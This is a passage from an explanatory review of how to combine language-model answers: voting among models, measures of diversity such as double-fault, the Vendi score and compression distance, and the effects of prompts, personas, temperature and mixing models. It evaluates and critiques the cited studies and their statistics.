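Suppose the best member scores 80%, D is 12% and F is 8%. The gain is 20 − 36 + 16 = 0 points. If F is 5% instead, the gain is 20 − 36 + 10 = −6 points. The second trio has a right answer in the pool on 95% of questions, compared with 92% for the first, so a perfect selector would do better with it. But its vote scores 74% instead of 80%, because with D fixed, fewer questions that all three miss means more questions on which two wrong members outvote a right one.

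### How often three models beat the best of them

Kim checked how these measures relate to the gain from voting among real models, using every possible trio from 30 models on MMLU-Pro (broad multiple-choice questions), 22 on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 20 on MuSiQue (questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs). MuSiQue answers are free text, so Kim counted how many members of each trio were right instead of matching their answers.

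| | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trios | 4,060 | 1,540 | 1,140 |
| Trios in which another member was right somewhere the best was wrong | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trios whose vote beat the best member | 9.95% | 4.68% | 0.61% |
| Average gain over the best member | −3.7 points | −2.7 | −7.1 |
| Rank correlation of strict diversity with mean inaccuracy | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.967 |

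The 100% figures are less impressive than they look, because a single question out of several hundred is enough to qualify. The vote rarely beat the best member, because it can correct that member only when the other two are both right. On average, the other two outvoted a correct answer from the best member 2.7 to 3.9 times as often as they corrected a wrong one.

These win rates partly result from the study's design. Kim included any MMLU-Pro model that scored between 40% and 92%, so many trios combine a strong model with two much weaker ones, which few people would choose. Kim also identified the best member from the same questions used to score the vote, information nobody has in advance. When Kim used half the questions to pick the best member and the other half for scoring, the vote still won in only 16.2%, 12.8% and 3.4% of trios.

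Strict diversity was almost the same thing as inaccuracy, so the raw correlations are misleading. The more a trio's members disagreed, the less the vote gained, with rank correlations of −0.69, −0.62 and −0.59 on the three benchmarks, probably because trios that disagree a lot tend to contain weak models. After Kim adjusted for the best member's accuracy and the trio's mean accuracy, disagreement correlated with larger gains on MMLU-Pro (+0.29) and TruthfulQA (+0.25) but not on MuSiQue (−0.13).

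Double-fault kept the expected sign after the same adjustment, at −0.40, −0.52 and −0.18, meaning that trios with fewer shared failures gained more. Some of this association follows from the formula for the gain, which contains −3D. The association weakened to −0.28, −0.20 and −0.07 when Kim adjusted for the accuracy of all three members, and on MuSiQue it was indistinguishable from zero. On held-out questions, none of the five measures Kim studied added much to a prediction that already used each member's accuracy.

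Shared errors can still matter a great deal. In the invented trios above, changing F alone moved the vote by six points. But summary statistics from a varied set of models mostly reflect how good the models are, so Kim recommends comparing candidates of similar accuracy before looking at diversity.

### Predicting the gain from a second model

*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) tries to separate the effects of accuracy and overlap for a pair of models, a stronger one with accuracy p and a weaker one with accuracy q. Adding the weaker model could rescue the answer on the share r of questions that only it gets right, but could do damage on the share d that only the stronger model gets right. Since p and q both include the questions that both models get right, d − r = p − q. The larger the gap in accuracy, the more the questions where the weaker model could do damage outnumber those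 it could rescue.

Ali measured how much of each share a vote converts. Ten open models of 20 to 31 billion parameters each answered 3,000 graduate-level science questions from the benchmark SuperGPQA 24 times. Ali then pooled the attempts of every pair, giving the weaker model 40% of the voting weight and the stronger one 60%. On average, the pooled vote got 34% of the rescue questions right and lost 17% of the damage questions. So:

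gain ≈ 0.34r − 0.17d

At this weighting, adding the weaker model helps only if the damage share is less than about twice the rescue share. Ali found that questions both models got right or both got wrong barely affected the gain.

To estimate r, one needs to know how much the two models' right answers overlap. The ordinary correlation between their right and wrong answers is a poor guide, because its highest possible value depends on their accuracies. Suppose a model with 90% accuracy joins one with 50%, and the weaker model is right only on questions that the stronger one also gets right. The weaker model can't rescue anything, yet the correlation is only 0.33, which makes the pair look fairly diverse. Ali divides the correlation by its maximum for the two accuracies. The adjusted correlation, φ, is then 1 for this useless pair and 0 for independent models, and it gives the rescue share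 exactly:

r = q(1 − p)(1 − φ)

Google's Gemma-4-31B, the strongest model on SuperGPQA, illustrates the formula. A vote over its own 24 attempts scores 69.0%. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B scores 67.9%, and φ for the two is 0.66, so r is about 7.2% and d about 8.3%. The formula predicts a gain of 1.1 points, and the actual gain was 1.5. MedGemma-27B has almost the same φ with Gemma-4-31B, 0.68, but scores only 46.7%, so r is about 4.6% and d about 27%. The formula predicts a loss of 2.9 points for this pair.

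Ali fixed the two conversion rates on SuperGPQA and tested the formula on two other sets of questions. One was GPQA Diamond. The other was a set of 98 digital-forensics questions, for which the models had to examine disk images and network traffic with software tools. Each entry is the rank correlation between a measure and the actual gain over the 45 pairs, except that the first two rows for forensics cover only the 28 pairs for which those correlations are defined:

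| Measure | SuperGPQA | GPQA Diamond | Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correlation | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Adjusted correlation φ | −0.85 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Accuracy gap p − q | −0.77 | −0.42 | −0.80 |
| Ali's formula | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.84 |

The formula is the only one of these that works reasonably well on all three, although its result on GPQA Diamond is weak. There it ranked the pairs better than chance, but its predictions of the size of the gain were slightly worse than always guessing zero. The gains on GPQA Diamond are noisy because it has only 198 questions.

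The formula also requires marked answers from both models on the same task. Anyone with two or more attempts per question from each model can pool them and measure the gain directly. On SuperGPQA, pooling two attempts from each model ranked the pairs better than the formula did, with a correlation of 0.90 instead of 0.73. The formula is therefore most useful when there is only one marked attempt per model, because a 40:60 vote between single attempts always goes to the stronger model and can't show a gain.

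Most pairs gained little or lost accuracy. At the 40:60 weighting, 20 of the 45 pairs improved on SuperGPQA, the best by 2.7 points. Only 11 pairs improved on GPQA Diamond and 7 on the forensics questions, where the average loss was 3.5 points. The forensics questions were hard, and the accuracy gaps between models were large compared with the rescue shares.

An accuracy gap within a pair limits the gain from even a perfect selector. That gain is exactly r, and Ali proves that for a given mean accuracy, each extra point of gap lowers the highest possible r by half a point.

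### Measuring variety in texts

All the measures described so far require an answer key, except the spread of numerical estimates. Measures of text variety, which count how many different things a set of texts contains, don't need one. The best known is the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) adapted from ecology in *The Vendi Score*. Ecologists describe a forest by its effective number of species. If ten species are equally common, the effective number is ten, but if one of them makes up nearly all the trees, it is close to one.

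Texts don't come sorted into species, so the user first chooses a function that scores the similarity of any two texts from 0 to 1. The function might compare wording, or it might compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to represent a text's meaning. The similarities among n texts form an n-by-n table. Dividing the table by n and computing its eigenvalues gives n numbers that add up to one, much like the shares of species in a forest. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

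Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. The Vendi score is 1 when all the texts are identical and n when they have nothing in common. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a taxonomy of such measures, notes that most measures in this family also work as effective numbers. The effective number of votes is a similar idea, but it counts independent successes and failures instead of distinct texts.

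If two answers count as similar only when they are equal, the eigenvalues for the earlier pool of five answers (60, 60, 50, 70 and 60) are 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the Vendi score is about 2.6. For two texts with a similarity of 0.8, the score is about 1.4.

Friedman and Dieng prefer the Vendi score to the average dissimilarity between pairs, which barely changes as more kinds of item are added to a set that already has many. The Vendi score doubles when the number of equally common, wholly different kinds doubles. It also accounts for correlations between features, so a set in which every square is red and every circle is blue scores lower than one in which shapes and colours mix freely.

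The Vendi score depends on the similarity function. Two solutions to a maths problem can differ in almost every word and contain the same mistake, and a function that compares wording would rate them as diverse. The score also does not measure correctness. The pool of five would still score 2.6 if the right answer were 60, which would make three attempts right instead of one. Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a measure of quality.

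### Measuring how models write

A diversity measure that needs no answer key would be much more useful if it could predict which models will make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for such a measure by using an ordinary file compressor to compare how models put text together. A compressor shortens a file by exploiting its patterns, so compressing two texts with similar patterns together takes little more space than compressing one of them alone. If each text compresses to 1,000 bytes and the two together to 1,400, the second text adds 400 bytes, and the compression distance is 400/1,000, or 0.4. If the second text added nothing, the distance would be 0.

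Two texts can also seem close just because they have similar lengths or use the same characters. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every text 20 times, which keeps its length and characters but destroys their order. They used the distances between the shuffled texts to predict the real distances, and kept only the part of the real distances that this did not predict. The remaining score reflects the texts' order and structure.

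Tieman and Markou scored how differently each pair among 38 models wrote, using their replies to 100 open-ended chat prompts. They then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks, with five attempts per question, and recorded how much more often than chance two models gave the same wrong answer. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy and differences in meaning. The average rank correlation was modest, at −0.22, and ranged from almost nothing on GSM8K to −0.45 on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions.

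Distance in meaning, measured with embeddings, did not predict fewer shared wrong answers when the compression score was held fixed. This comparison depends somewhat on the tools. The correlation for the compression score shrank to −0.13 and −0.11 with two stronger embedding models, and it was also weaker with the common compressors gzip and bzip2. Removing each model's general tendencies from the measure gave larger correlations, of −0.25 to −0.28, which did not shrink consistently with the stronger embeddings. This suggests that the effect comes from particular pairs of models rather than from a few unusual models.

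To test whether the score helps to choose an ensemble, Tieman and Markou used it to compute a Vendi score for all 501,942 possible groups of five models. They compared the 200 most diverse groups with matched groups whose members were about as accurate. A group gave an answer only when at least three members agreed on it. The diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the matched groups' 12.7, and slightly more right answers (72.4 compared with 71.6). Choosing groups by distance in meaning removed only 0.3 to 0.5 wrong answers per 100 questions, depending on the embedding model.

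Wrong answers fell on all ten benchmarks, and right answers rose on all but Humanity's Last Exam. On that benchmark, the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, the largest reduction on any benchmark, but also 1.2 fewer right ones, down from 12.4 to 11.2. They left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered because no three members agreed. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

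The diverse groups did better than other groups of five, but not better than their best member. Tieman and Markou used half of the questions to identify that member and the other half to score it, and it got 84.7% right. A plurality vote of the five got 78.1%.

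## Varying prompts, personas and sampling within one model

Running the same prompt more times can't change a model's most common answer to a question, but changing the prompt or the sampling can. Either change can also make individual answers worse.

### Mixing two prompts

On the invented test of 100 questions, an unlimited vote scored 80. Suppose a second prompt does much better on the hard questions and much worse on the middle ones. Each cell below gives the share of right attempts, then the share that give the most common wrong answer, which is the same for both prompts:

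| Questions | First prompt | Second prompt | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 90%, 10% at most | 75%, 10% at most | 82.5%, 10% at most |
| 30 middle | 40%, 10% | 10%, 50% | 25%, 30% |
| 20 hard | 10%, 70% | 75%, 10% | 42.5%, 40% |
| Score of an unlimited vote | 80 | 70 | 70 |

Mixing the prompts half and half makes the vote right on the 20 hard questions but wrong on the 30 middle ones, so its score falls from 80 to 70. On the middle questions, half of the second prompt's attempts give the same wrong answer, which is enough to outvote a right answer that had won with 40% of the votes before the mixing.

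Mixing the two prompts looks better on the usual measures. If each attempt uses one of the two prompts at random, the correlation r between attempts falls from 0.44 to 0.28, and eight attempts count as 2.7 effective votes instead of 1.95. With four attempts from each prompt, pass@8 rises from 90.9% to 97.4%. A good enough selector would therefore do better with the mix, although voting does worse.

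Changing the proportions doesn't help. If the second prompt supplies less than about 43% of the attempts, the vote still scores 80, and if it supplies more than 48%, the vote scores 70. In between, the vote gets both groups wrong and scores 50. But if the second prompt's wrong answers on the middle questions were scattered, with at most 10% on any one answer, the half-and-half vote would get all 100 questions right.

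### Temperature and other sampling methods

The best temperature is usually higher for a vote than for a single answer, because extra errors do little harm to a vote when they are spread across different wrong answers. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) reports that as the temperature rose, single attempts became less accurate while votes over many attempts became more accurate, often doing best near 1.0. The best temperature was lower when there were fewer attempts.

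Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, found the same pattern with Mistral-7B, a small open model, on competition maths. For a fixed number of attempts, accuracy rose with the temperature to a single peak and then slowly fell. The peak moved to higher temperatures as they added attempts, but barely moved beyond 32 attempts. They suggest temperatures of about 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models with extra training on the task, which they think can vary their answers more without producing poor ones.

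Du and colleagues also give a way to choose the temperature without an answer key. They measure the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is how uncertain each choice is, at a range of temperatures. As the temperature rises, entropy grows slowly and then jumps. They attribute the jump to compounding errors, since one badly chosen token makes further mistakes more likely. They set the temperature where the jump begins, or 0.1 higher when a scorer will pick the best attempt, because then only one attempt has to be good. This beat using one fixed temperature for every model, though they tested older models without reasoning training.

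Users of the strongest commercial models, who can't set the temperature, may get little variety on questions that are easy for the models. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, with five attempts at each. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 95% of the questions, and voting added less than two points for each. Two small models did so on only 35% and 45% of the questions, and voting added 3.9 and 4.9 points.

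Ku concludes that strong models repeat their few errors, so voting can't correct them. GPT-5's results don't quite fit this. Voting corrected 18 of the 28 questions its first attempts missed, without making any correct answers wrong. But GPT-5 scored 98.8% in a separate run with one attempt per question, almost the same as the vote's 99.0%, so its first attempts may just have been unlucky.

Agents are models that take a series of actions, such as searches. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that higher temperatures made all four tested models take more varied sequences of actions. Voting still helped less than it does on single-step maths. An agent that searches for the wrong person at step two tends to carry that mistake through all the later steps.

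Another method changes where the sampling starts. In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues had a model write the first 2,048 tokens of one answer at temperature zero, found the point where it was least confident, and drew 32 continuations from there. The continuations share everything before that point, which saves tokens. For Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME problems, one ordinary attempt scored 68.7%, a vote over 32 separate attempts scored 80.1%, and a vote over the 32 continuations scored 81.8% with 30% fewer tokens than the separate attempts. The method matched or beat separate attempts in most of nine tests, but it scored almost five points lower on GPQA Diamond with a small DeepSeek model.

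Their explanation is less well supported than their results. The printed formula scores each step by the average log-probability of its ten most likely tokens and picks the step with the lowest score. That average is highest when the ten tokens are equally likely and falls as one becomes much more likely than the others, so the formula as printed would pick the step where the model is most certain.

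### Rewording the question

Rewording a prompt can create about as much variety as sampling. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) asked five models to grade texts using the original instructions and four rewordings that human readers had judged equivalent. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance agreement. Five runs with identical instructions agreed at 0.89 at almost zero temperature and at 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7. Runs with the five different wordings at almost zero temperature agreed at 0.40 on average. Ten human annotators who worked from the same rewordings agreed at about 0.80.

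Such variety doesn't make the average answer better. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that rewording the options of multiple-choice questions changed some answers from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, with no consistent gain. Ku instead shuffled the options on the law school questions. The two small models switched between right and wrong on 25% to 30% of the questions, about equally in each direction, while the stronger models switched on at most 6%.

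Variety could still help a vote if it does not lower quality. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *Exchange of Perspective Prompting Enhances Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a model rewrite each maths problem as a list of premises followed by the core question. GPT-3.5 averaged 83.3% on six sets of problems in their original form and 82.1% in the rewritten form. Sun and Zhang then gave the answer to each version as a hint for solving the other, and repeated this until the answers agreed or stopped changing, which raised the average to 84.9%. With two Qwen2.5 models on harder maths, the method beat self-consistency by between 1.2 and 3.9 points. Some of the gain may come from exchanging hints rather than from rewording, since Sun and Zhang did not test an exchange between two answers to the same wording.

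The most direct comparison of rewordings with a mix of models is by Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*. They used yes-or-no questions from three benchmarks: BoolQ (general knowledge), StrategyQA (questions that need several implied steps) and PubMedQA (medical research). GPT-3.5 wrote three interpretations of each question. In one kind of ensemble, a single model answered all three and a majority vote decided. In the other, three models answered the same interpretation. Rosales and Miret compared each vote with its best member:

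| Models | Vote over three rewordings | Vote over three models |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 | −1.35 points | −3.73 points |
| Llama 2 and two versions of Llama 3 | +11.12 | −10.53 |

Rewording comes out ahead in both rows, but it is worthwhile only if the vote beats the same model answering the original question, which it did in 9 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. With the vote, GPT-4's score fell from 80.4% to 77.9% on BoolQ and from 74.9% to 69.7% on StrategyQA, but rose from 68.5% to 81.8% on PubMedQA. Rosales and Miret don't report a vote over three answers to the original question, so the effect of rewording can't be separated from that of extra attempts.

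The Llama gain is also doubtful because the reported scores are inconsistent. Llama 2 scored 9.4%, 8.0% and 9.7% on the three BoolQ interpretations, yet the vote scored 39.4%. Even choosing the correct answer whenever any of the three gave it could score at most 27.1%, the sum of their scores, so the vote and its members' scores can't come from the same extracted answers. The software had to find a yes or a no in free text, and it counted replies such as "unclear" as wrong. Scores far below 50% on yes-or-no questions suggest that it often found neither.

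### Assigned strategies and the AIMO 3 study

Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested assigned strategies on a much harder task, the third AI Mathematical Olympiad progress prize, which sets 50 olympiad-level problems with numerical answers and allows five hours on one graphics processor. The system ran OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B at a temperature of 1.0. It made up to eight attempts per problem and stopped early when four gave the same answer. Each attempt could run Python code. The vote gave slightly more weight to attempts in which the model was more confident.

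The original prompt asked the model to explore, plan and verify. Three alternatives told it to try small cases, to work backwards, or to classify the problem and recall a standard technique. Nitarach also tried prompts that asked for code or for equations first:

| Prompts for the eight attempts | Score out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Original only | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| Five original, one of each alternative | 40 |
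| Three original, two small cases, two backwards, one classify | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
| Small cases only | 37 |
| Backwards only | 39 |
| Classify only | 36 |
| Code first only | 41, 38 and 34 |
| Equations first only | 39 |
| Original only, with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B | 31.0 (average of 3 runs) |

Nitarach's table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that more prompt diversity makes performance worse. The 21 baseline runs, all with the same settings, ranged from 34 to 42 with a standard deviation of 1.7, while each of the three prompt mixes had only one run. Two mixes scored above the baseline average and the third scored 1.3 below it. The three mixes average 39.3, the same as the baseline. With so few runs, a real gain or loss of a point or two could easily go unnoticed.

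There is better evidence that the alternative prompts are weaker on their own. The seven runs that used a single alternative average 37.7, which is 1.6 points below the original and a larger gap than chance would usually produce. If the alternatives are weaker but mixes containing them do no worse than the original, variety may have made up some of the loss, but three runs are too few to tell.

The temperature results have the same weakness. Single runs at 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 scored 38, 40 and 37. Nitarach calls 1.0 optimal, although it scored 39.3, below the 40 at 0.8. At 0.5, where sampling produces less variety for the prompts to duplicate, the equal mix scored 36 and the original prompt scored 38, again with one run each.

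Nitarach explains the lack of improvement by arguing that the attempts' errors were already uncorrelated, so that varied prompts had nothing to remove. The evidence is an estimate of the correlation for each problem, computed from the number of right votes, v, among N attempts:

estimate = [v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − (v/N)²] / [(v/N)(1 − v/N)]

In the numerator, the first term is the share of pairs in which both attempts are right, and the second is the share that independent attempts would be expected to produce. All 19 estimates in the study are negative, but the formula gives a negative number whatever the votes. Over a common denominator, the numerator is:

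v[N(v − 1) − v(N − 1)] / (N²(N − 1)) = −v(N − v) / (N²(N − 1))

The denominator of the estimate is v(N − v)/N². Dividing one by the other cancels v altogether:

estimate = −1/(N − 1)

The formula gives −0.143 for any eight attempts at a problem, whether one or seven were right, and −0.5 for any three. The study reports exactly these values, so they give no information about the model's errors. The formula compares attempts with the success rate on the same problem, but the correlation that weakens a vote is the one across problems. It must also exclude problems where the attempts were all right or all wrong, because it would divide by zero, and these are the clearest cases of attempts succeeding or failing together.

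Nitarach also argues that better selection could gain more than better prompts. The best run scored 42, which is 3.5 points below pass@20, which the competition's hosts put at about 45.5. Nitarach gives this gap as six points, but 6.2 is the gap from the average run. Both gaps overstate what better selection could recover, because twenty attempts will contain some right answers that eight miss. A verifier that recognised right answers could recover part of the rest.

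The comparison between models gives much stronger evidence. The smaller model scored 35, 28 and 30 in its three runs, so its average is 8.3 points below the larger model's, far more than the variation between runs can explain. Using a better model clearly mattered more than any of these prompts, but the study can't show that varied prompts are useless.

### Where varied prompts helped

GPT-OSS-120B did benefit from varied prompts on another task. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) used it and Qwen3.5-35B to judge whether proofs were correct, with 12 prompts that each focused on a different aspect of the proof. Together, the 12 prompts were more accurate than the best single prompt repeated 12 times, and their verdicts varied less between trials. The repeated prompt had an advantage in this comparison, because its voting threshold was chosen after the results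 showed which worked best.

The nature of the task probably explains the difference. A checker who looks only at the algebra will keep missing a gap in the logic, but one with a different checklist can find it. A verdict also has only two possible values, so random sampling can't spread wrong verdicts over many values, as it can with wrong answers to an olympiad problem. The olympiad strategies also all have to solve the same problem, while the checklists can look for different errors.

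*Dipper* (2024) describes a method that searches for a set of reasoning prompts that are both accurate and varied. On reasoning tasks with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the method beat repeated sampling of one prompt, whether the answer was picked by a vote or by a reward model.

The benefit didn't carry over to every model. In *MIRAGE*, Lagzian, Anumasa and Liu (2025) ran Dipper with five prompts to compare it with their own method. On GSM8K, ChatGPT-4o scored 81.8% with Dipper and 90.7% with one ordinary step-by-step attempt. On MATH-500, it scored higher with Dipper, at 75.6% against 65.0%.

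Lagzian and colleagues' own method starts from a list of 20 perspectives, such as algebra, probability and network flow, and trains a small model to choose which ones to apply to each question. The training rewards a correct majority vote and slightly penalises each extra perspective. On general-knowledge questions not used in training, a vote over eight randomly chosen perspectives scored 63.1%, compared with 74.0% for about eight chosen by the trained model and 74.5% for all 20. These are single runs without a vote over eight plain attempts for comparison, so they show that unsuitable perspectives lower accuracy but not that suitable ones beat ordinary sampling.

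Much of the apparent disagreement among these trials comes from their different baselines. Nitarach compared varied prompts with eight attempts from a strong prompt and found no measurable difference. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* made the same kind of comparison and found a gain, as did *Dipper* with a much weaker model. Rosales and Miret compared rewordings with a mix of models of very unequal quality, which is an easy baseline to beat.

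### Expert personas

Telling a model that it is an expert is the most popular way to vary a prompt, but in most controlled tests it does little for accuracy. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tried 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions with four families of models. On the whole, prompts with a role were no more accurate than prompts without one, and the effect of any particular role was largely random.

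In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks covering facts, reasoning and maths, always at temperature zero. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Llama-3.1-70B improved most often, on 37% of the tasks, when it played a moderately specialised expert. When Gemma-2-27B played a very narrow expert, it got worse on 22% of the tasks and improved on 11%.

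Details unrelated to the task could do more harm. In the worst case, giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered its performance by almost 30 points. Adding such details can therefore make a pool of answers more varied but reduce its quality by a large and unpredictable amount.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clearer loss of accuracy. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36, because only a double one gives less. With a maths expert persona, it wrongly counted nine outcomes below 3. But personas improved tone, formatting and safety. A "safety monitor"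 persona raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona pushes a model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. But in models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, nearly any persona improved scores on reasoning, coding and science, and an expert persona matched to the question did no better than a random one. The researchers think the extra text simply prompts these models to use the reasoning they learned in training.

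The main evidence in favour of expert roles comes from *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models on seven benchmarks. In about two thirds of cases, a prompt that combined a role with an instruction to think step by step beat both a plain prompt and a step-by-step prompt without a role.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the paper reports only the best role and wording for each case. For the open models, the main test compared six prompts with a role (two roles, each in three positions) against two prompts without one. If all eight prompts were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best prompt with a role would still beat the better prompt without one 75% of the time.

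Their largest gain, 44 points for Gemma3-12B on a set of five-option algebra questions, probably has a mundane explanation. The scoring software took the first text that looked like an answer, so the role may mainly have changed how the model laid out its reply. Without a role, the model scored only 23.2%, close to the 20% expected from guessing, although it solved 85% of the GSM8K problems with the same kind of prompt. Khan and colleagues also did no significance tests on individual cases and left out reasoning models.

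An unsuitable role can sharply reduce accuracy. GPT-4o-mini scored 78.7% on the algebra questions with an expert role and 20.1% as a poet. A pool that includes the poet would be more diverse by most measures, but only because it contains more wrong answers.

Reasoning models are less sensitive to the prompt. One of Ku's prompts told the model it was an instructor with a perfect score on the law school test and gave it a method for eliminating wrong options. GPT-5 scored 98.6% with this prompt and 98.8% without it, and the smallest model scored 57.9% with it and 56.7% without. None of the eight models showed a significant difference on the 1,037 questions. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (2026) reports that giving models a low-ability role also left their problem-solving largely intact. If a persona changes the style of an answer but not the reasoning, attempts under different personas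 will probably share most of their errors.

Personas that do poorly alone can still combine well. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) tested groups of 18 and 13 personas on judging how alike stories are. The group of 18 was more accurate by majority vote, even though it contained the five worst individual personas and the group of 13 supplied most of the five best. Its larger size wasn't the reason, since majority votes among random sets of 13 of its personas averaged 75.8% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for all 18.

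Picking the best personas in advance barely helped. A search on 200 practice questions found a set of eight that scored 82.0% on those questions but 70.5% on the test questions, where a simple vote over all the personas scored 70.3%. The search had mostly found personas that happened to suit the practice questions.

A persona's effect also varies from question to question. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes the effects on accuracy in earlier work as small, uneven and hard to predict. It also mentions a study in which a model answered each question with and without a persona, and choosing between the two responses improved reasoning accuracy. That approach needs a way to tell which response is better.

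### Several answers from one run

A user can also ask for several different answers in a single run. The model can then use its earlier answers to avoid repeating itself, which it can't do across separate runs. But the answers are no longer independent. A misreading in the first answer can carry over to all the others, and an instruction to be different can push the model away from a right answer it has already given. Counting these answers as votes would be a mistake, since the model may have given the later ones only because the user asked for alternatives.

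*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* has the closest test, though it asked for several checks of one proof instead of several answers to one question. Its 12 prompts, merged into one long prompt and run once, did about as well as the basic prompt and worse than the 12 separate runs. Listing viewpoints in one prompt therefore did not replace independent attempts, though the comparison was not at equal cost because the single run was much cheaper.

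## Combining different models

A new prompt or persona doesn't change what a model learned in training, so a gap in its knowledge can affect every attempt. A model from another company may have different gaps. People who argue for mixing models often cite a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which showed that a diverse group of problem solvers can beat a group of the best individual ones.

### When a diverse group beats an able one

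In Hong and Page's model, a problem has a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value. A solver starts from one solution and moves to better ones until it gets stuck. In a group, when one member gets stuck, another carries on from the same point, and the group stops when no member can find an improvement.

Suppose there are four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. One solver can get from 1 or 2 to 3 but no further. Another can get from 3 to 4 but is stuck at 1 and at 2. Over the four starting points, the first solver averages 3.25 and the second averages 2.75. Ten copies of the first solver still average 3.25, but a team with one of each always reaches 4.

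Hong and Page's theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, that for any other solution at least one solver can improve on it, and that one kind of solver does better on average than the rest. If we draw a very large population at random and pick the top scorers, they will all be copies of the best kind and get stuck in the same places. A random group of the same size, if it is large enough, contains every kind of solver and always reaches the best solution. In Hong and Page's simulation, ten random solvers did slightly better than the ten best.

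The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is nearly trivial, because its "able" group is one solver repeated. Thompson also found a gap in the theorem. If two solutions have the same value, a solver can move from one to the other without improving, and the group may never reach the best solution. The gap closes if no two solutions are assumed to tie. Thompson also argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the diversity explanation in 2019. That year, Patrick Grim, Singer and others found that the simulation's result depends on how random the problem is. On smoother problems, where skill carries over from one problem to the next, the best performers do better than a random group.

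Of Hong and Page's assumptions, the crucial one for language models is that every solver can tell which of two solutions is better. The group therefore has a perfect selector and never replaces a good solution with a worse one. Running a pool of programs from different models against thorough tests comes close to this. A plurality vote does not, because it can replace a right answer with a popular wrong one.

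### Do different models fail differently?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used recorded answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that both miss a multiple-choice question pick the same wrong option. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

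When two models both got a question wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. In a regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure was about 74%. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company added 7 points, a shared architecture added 8, and the same increase in accuracy added 5.

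Models from different companies can make the same errors. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models.

Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure corrects for accuracy and uses the probabilities models assign to each option. Some of the similarity may come from the questions, because the few that accurate models miss probably more often have a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as sharing an error.

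Different models also give similar answers to questions that have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor about time. The replies fell into two main groups, a large one that called time a river and a smaller one that called it a weaver.

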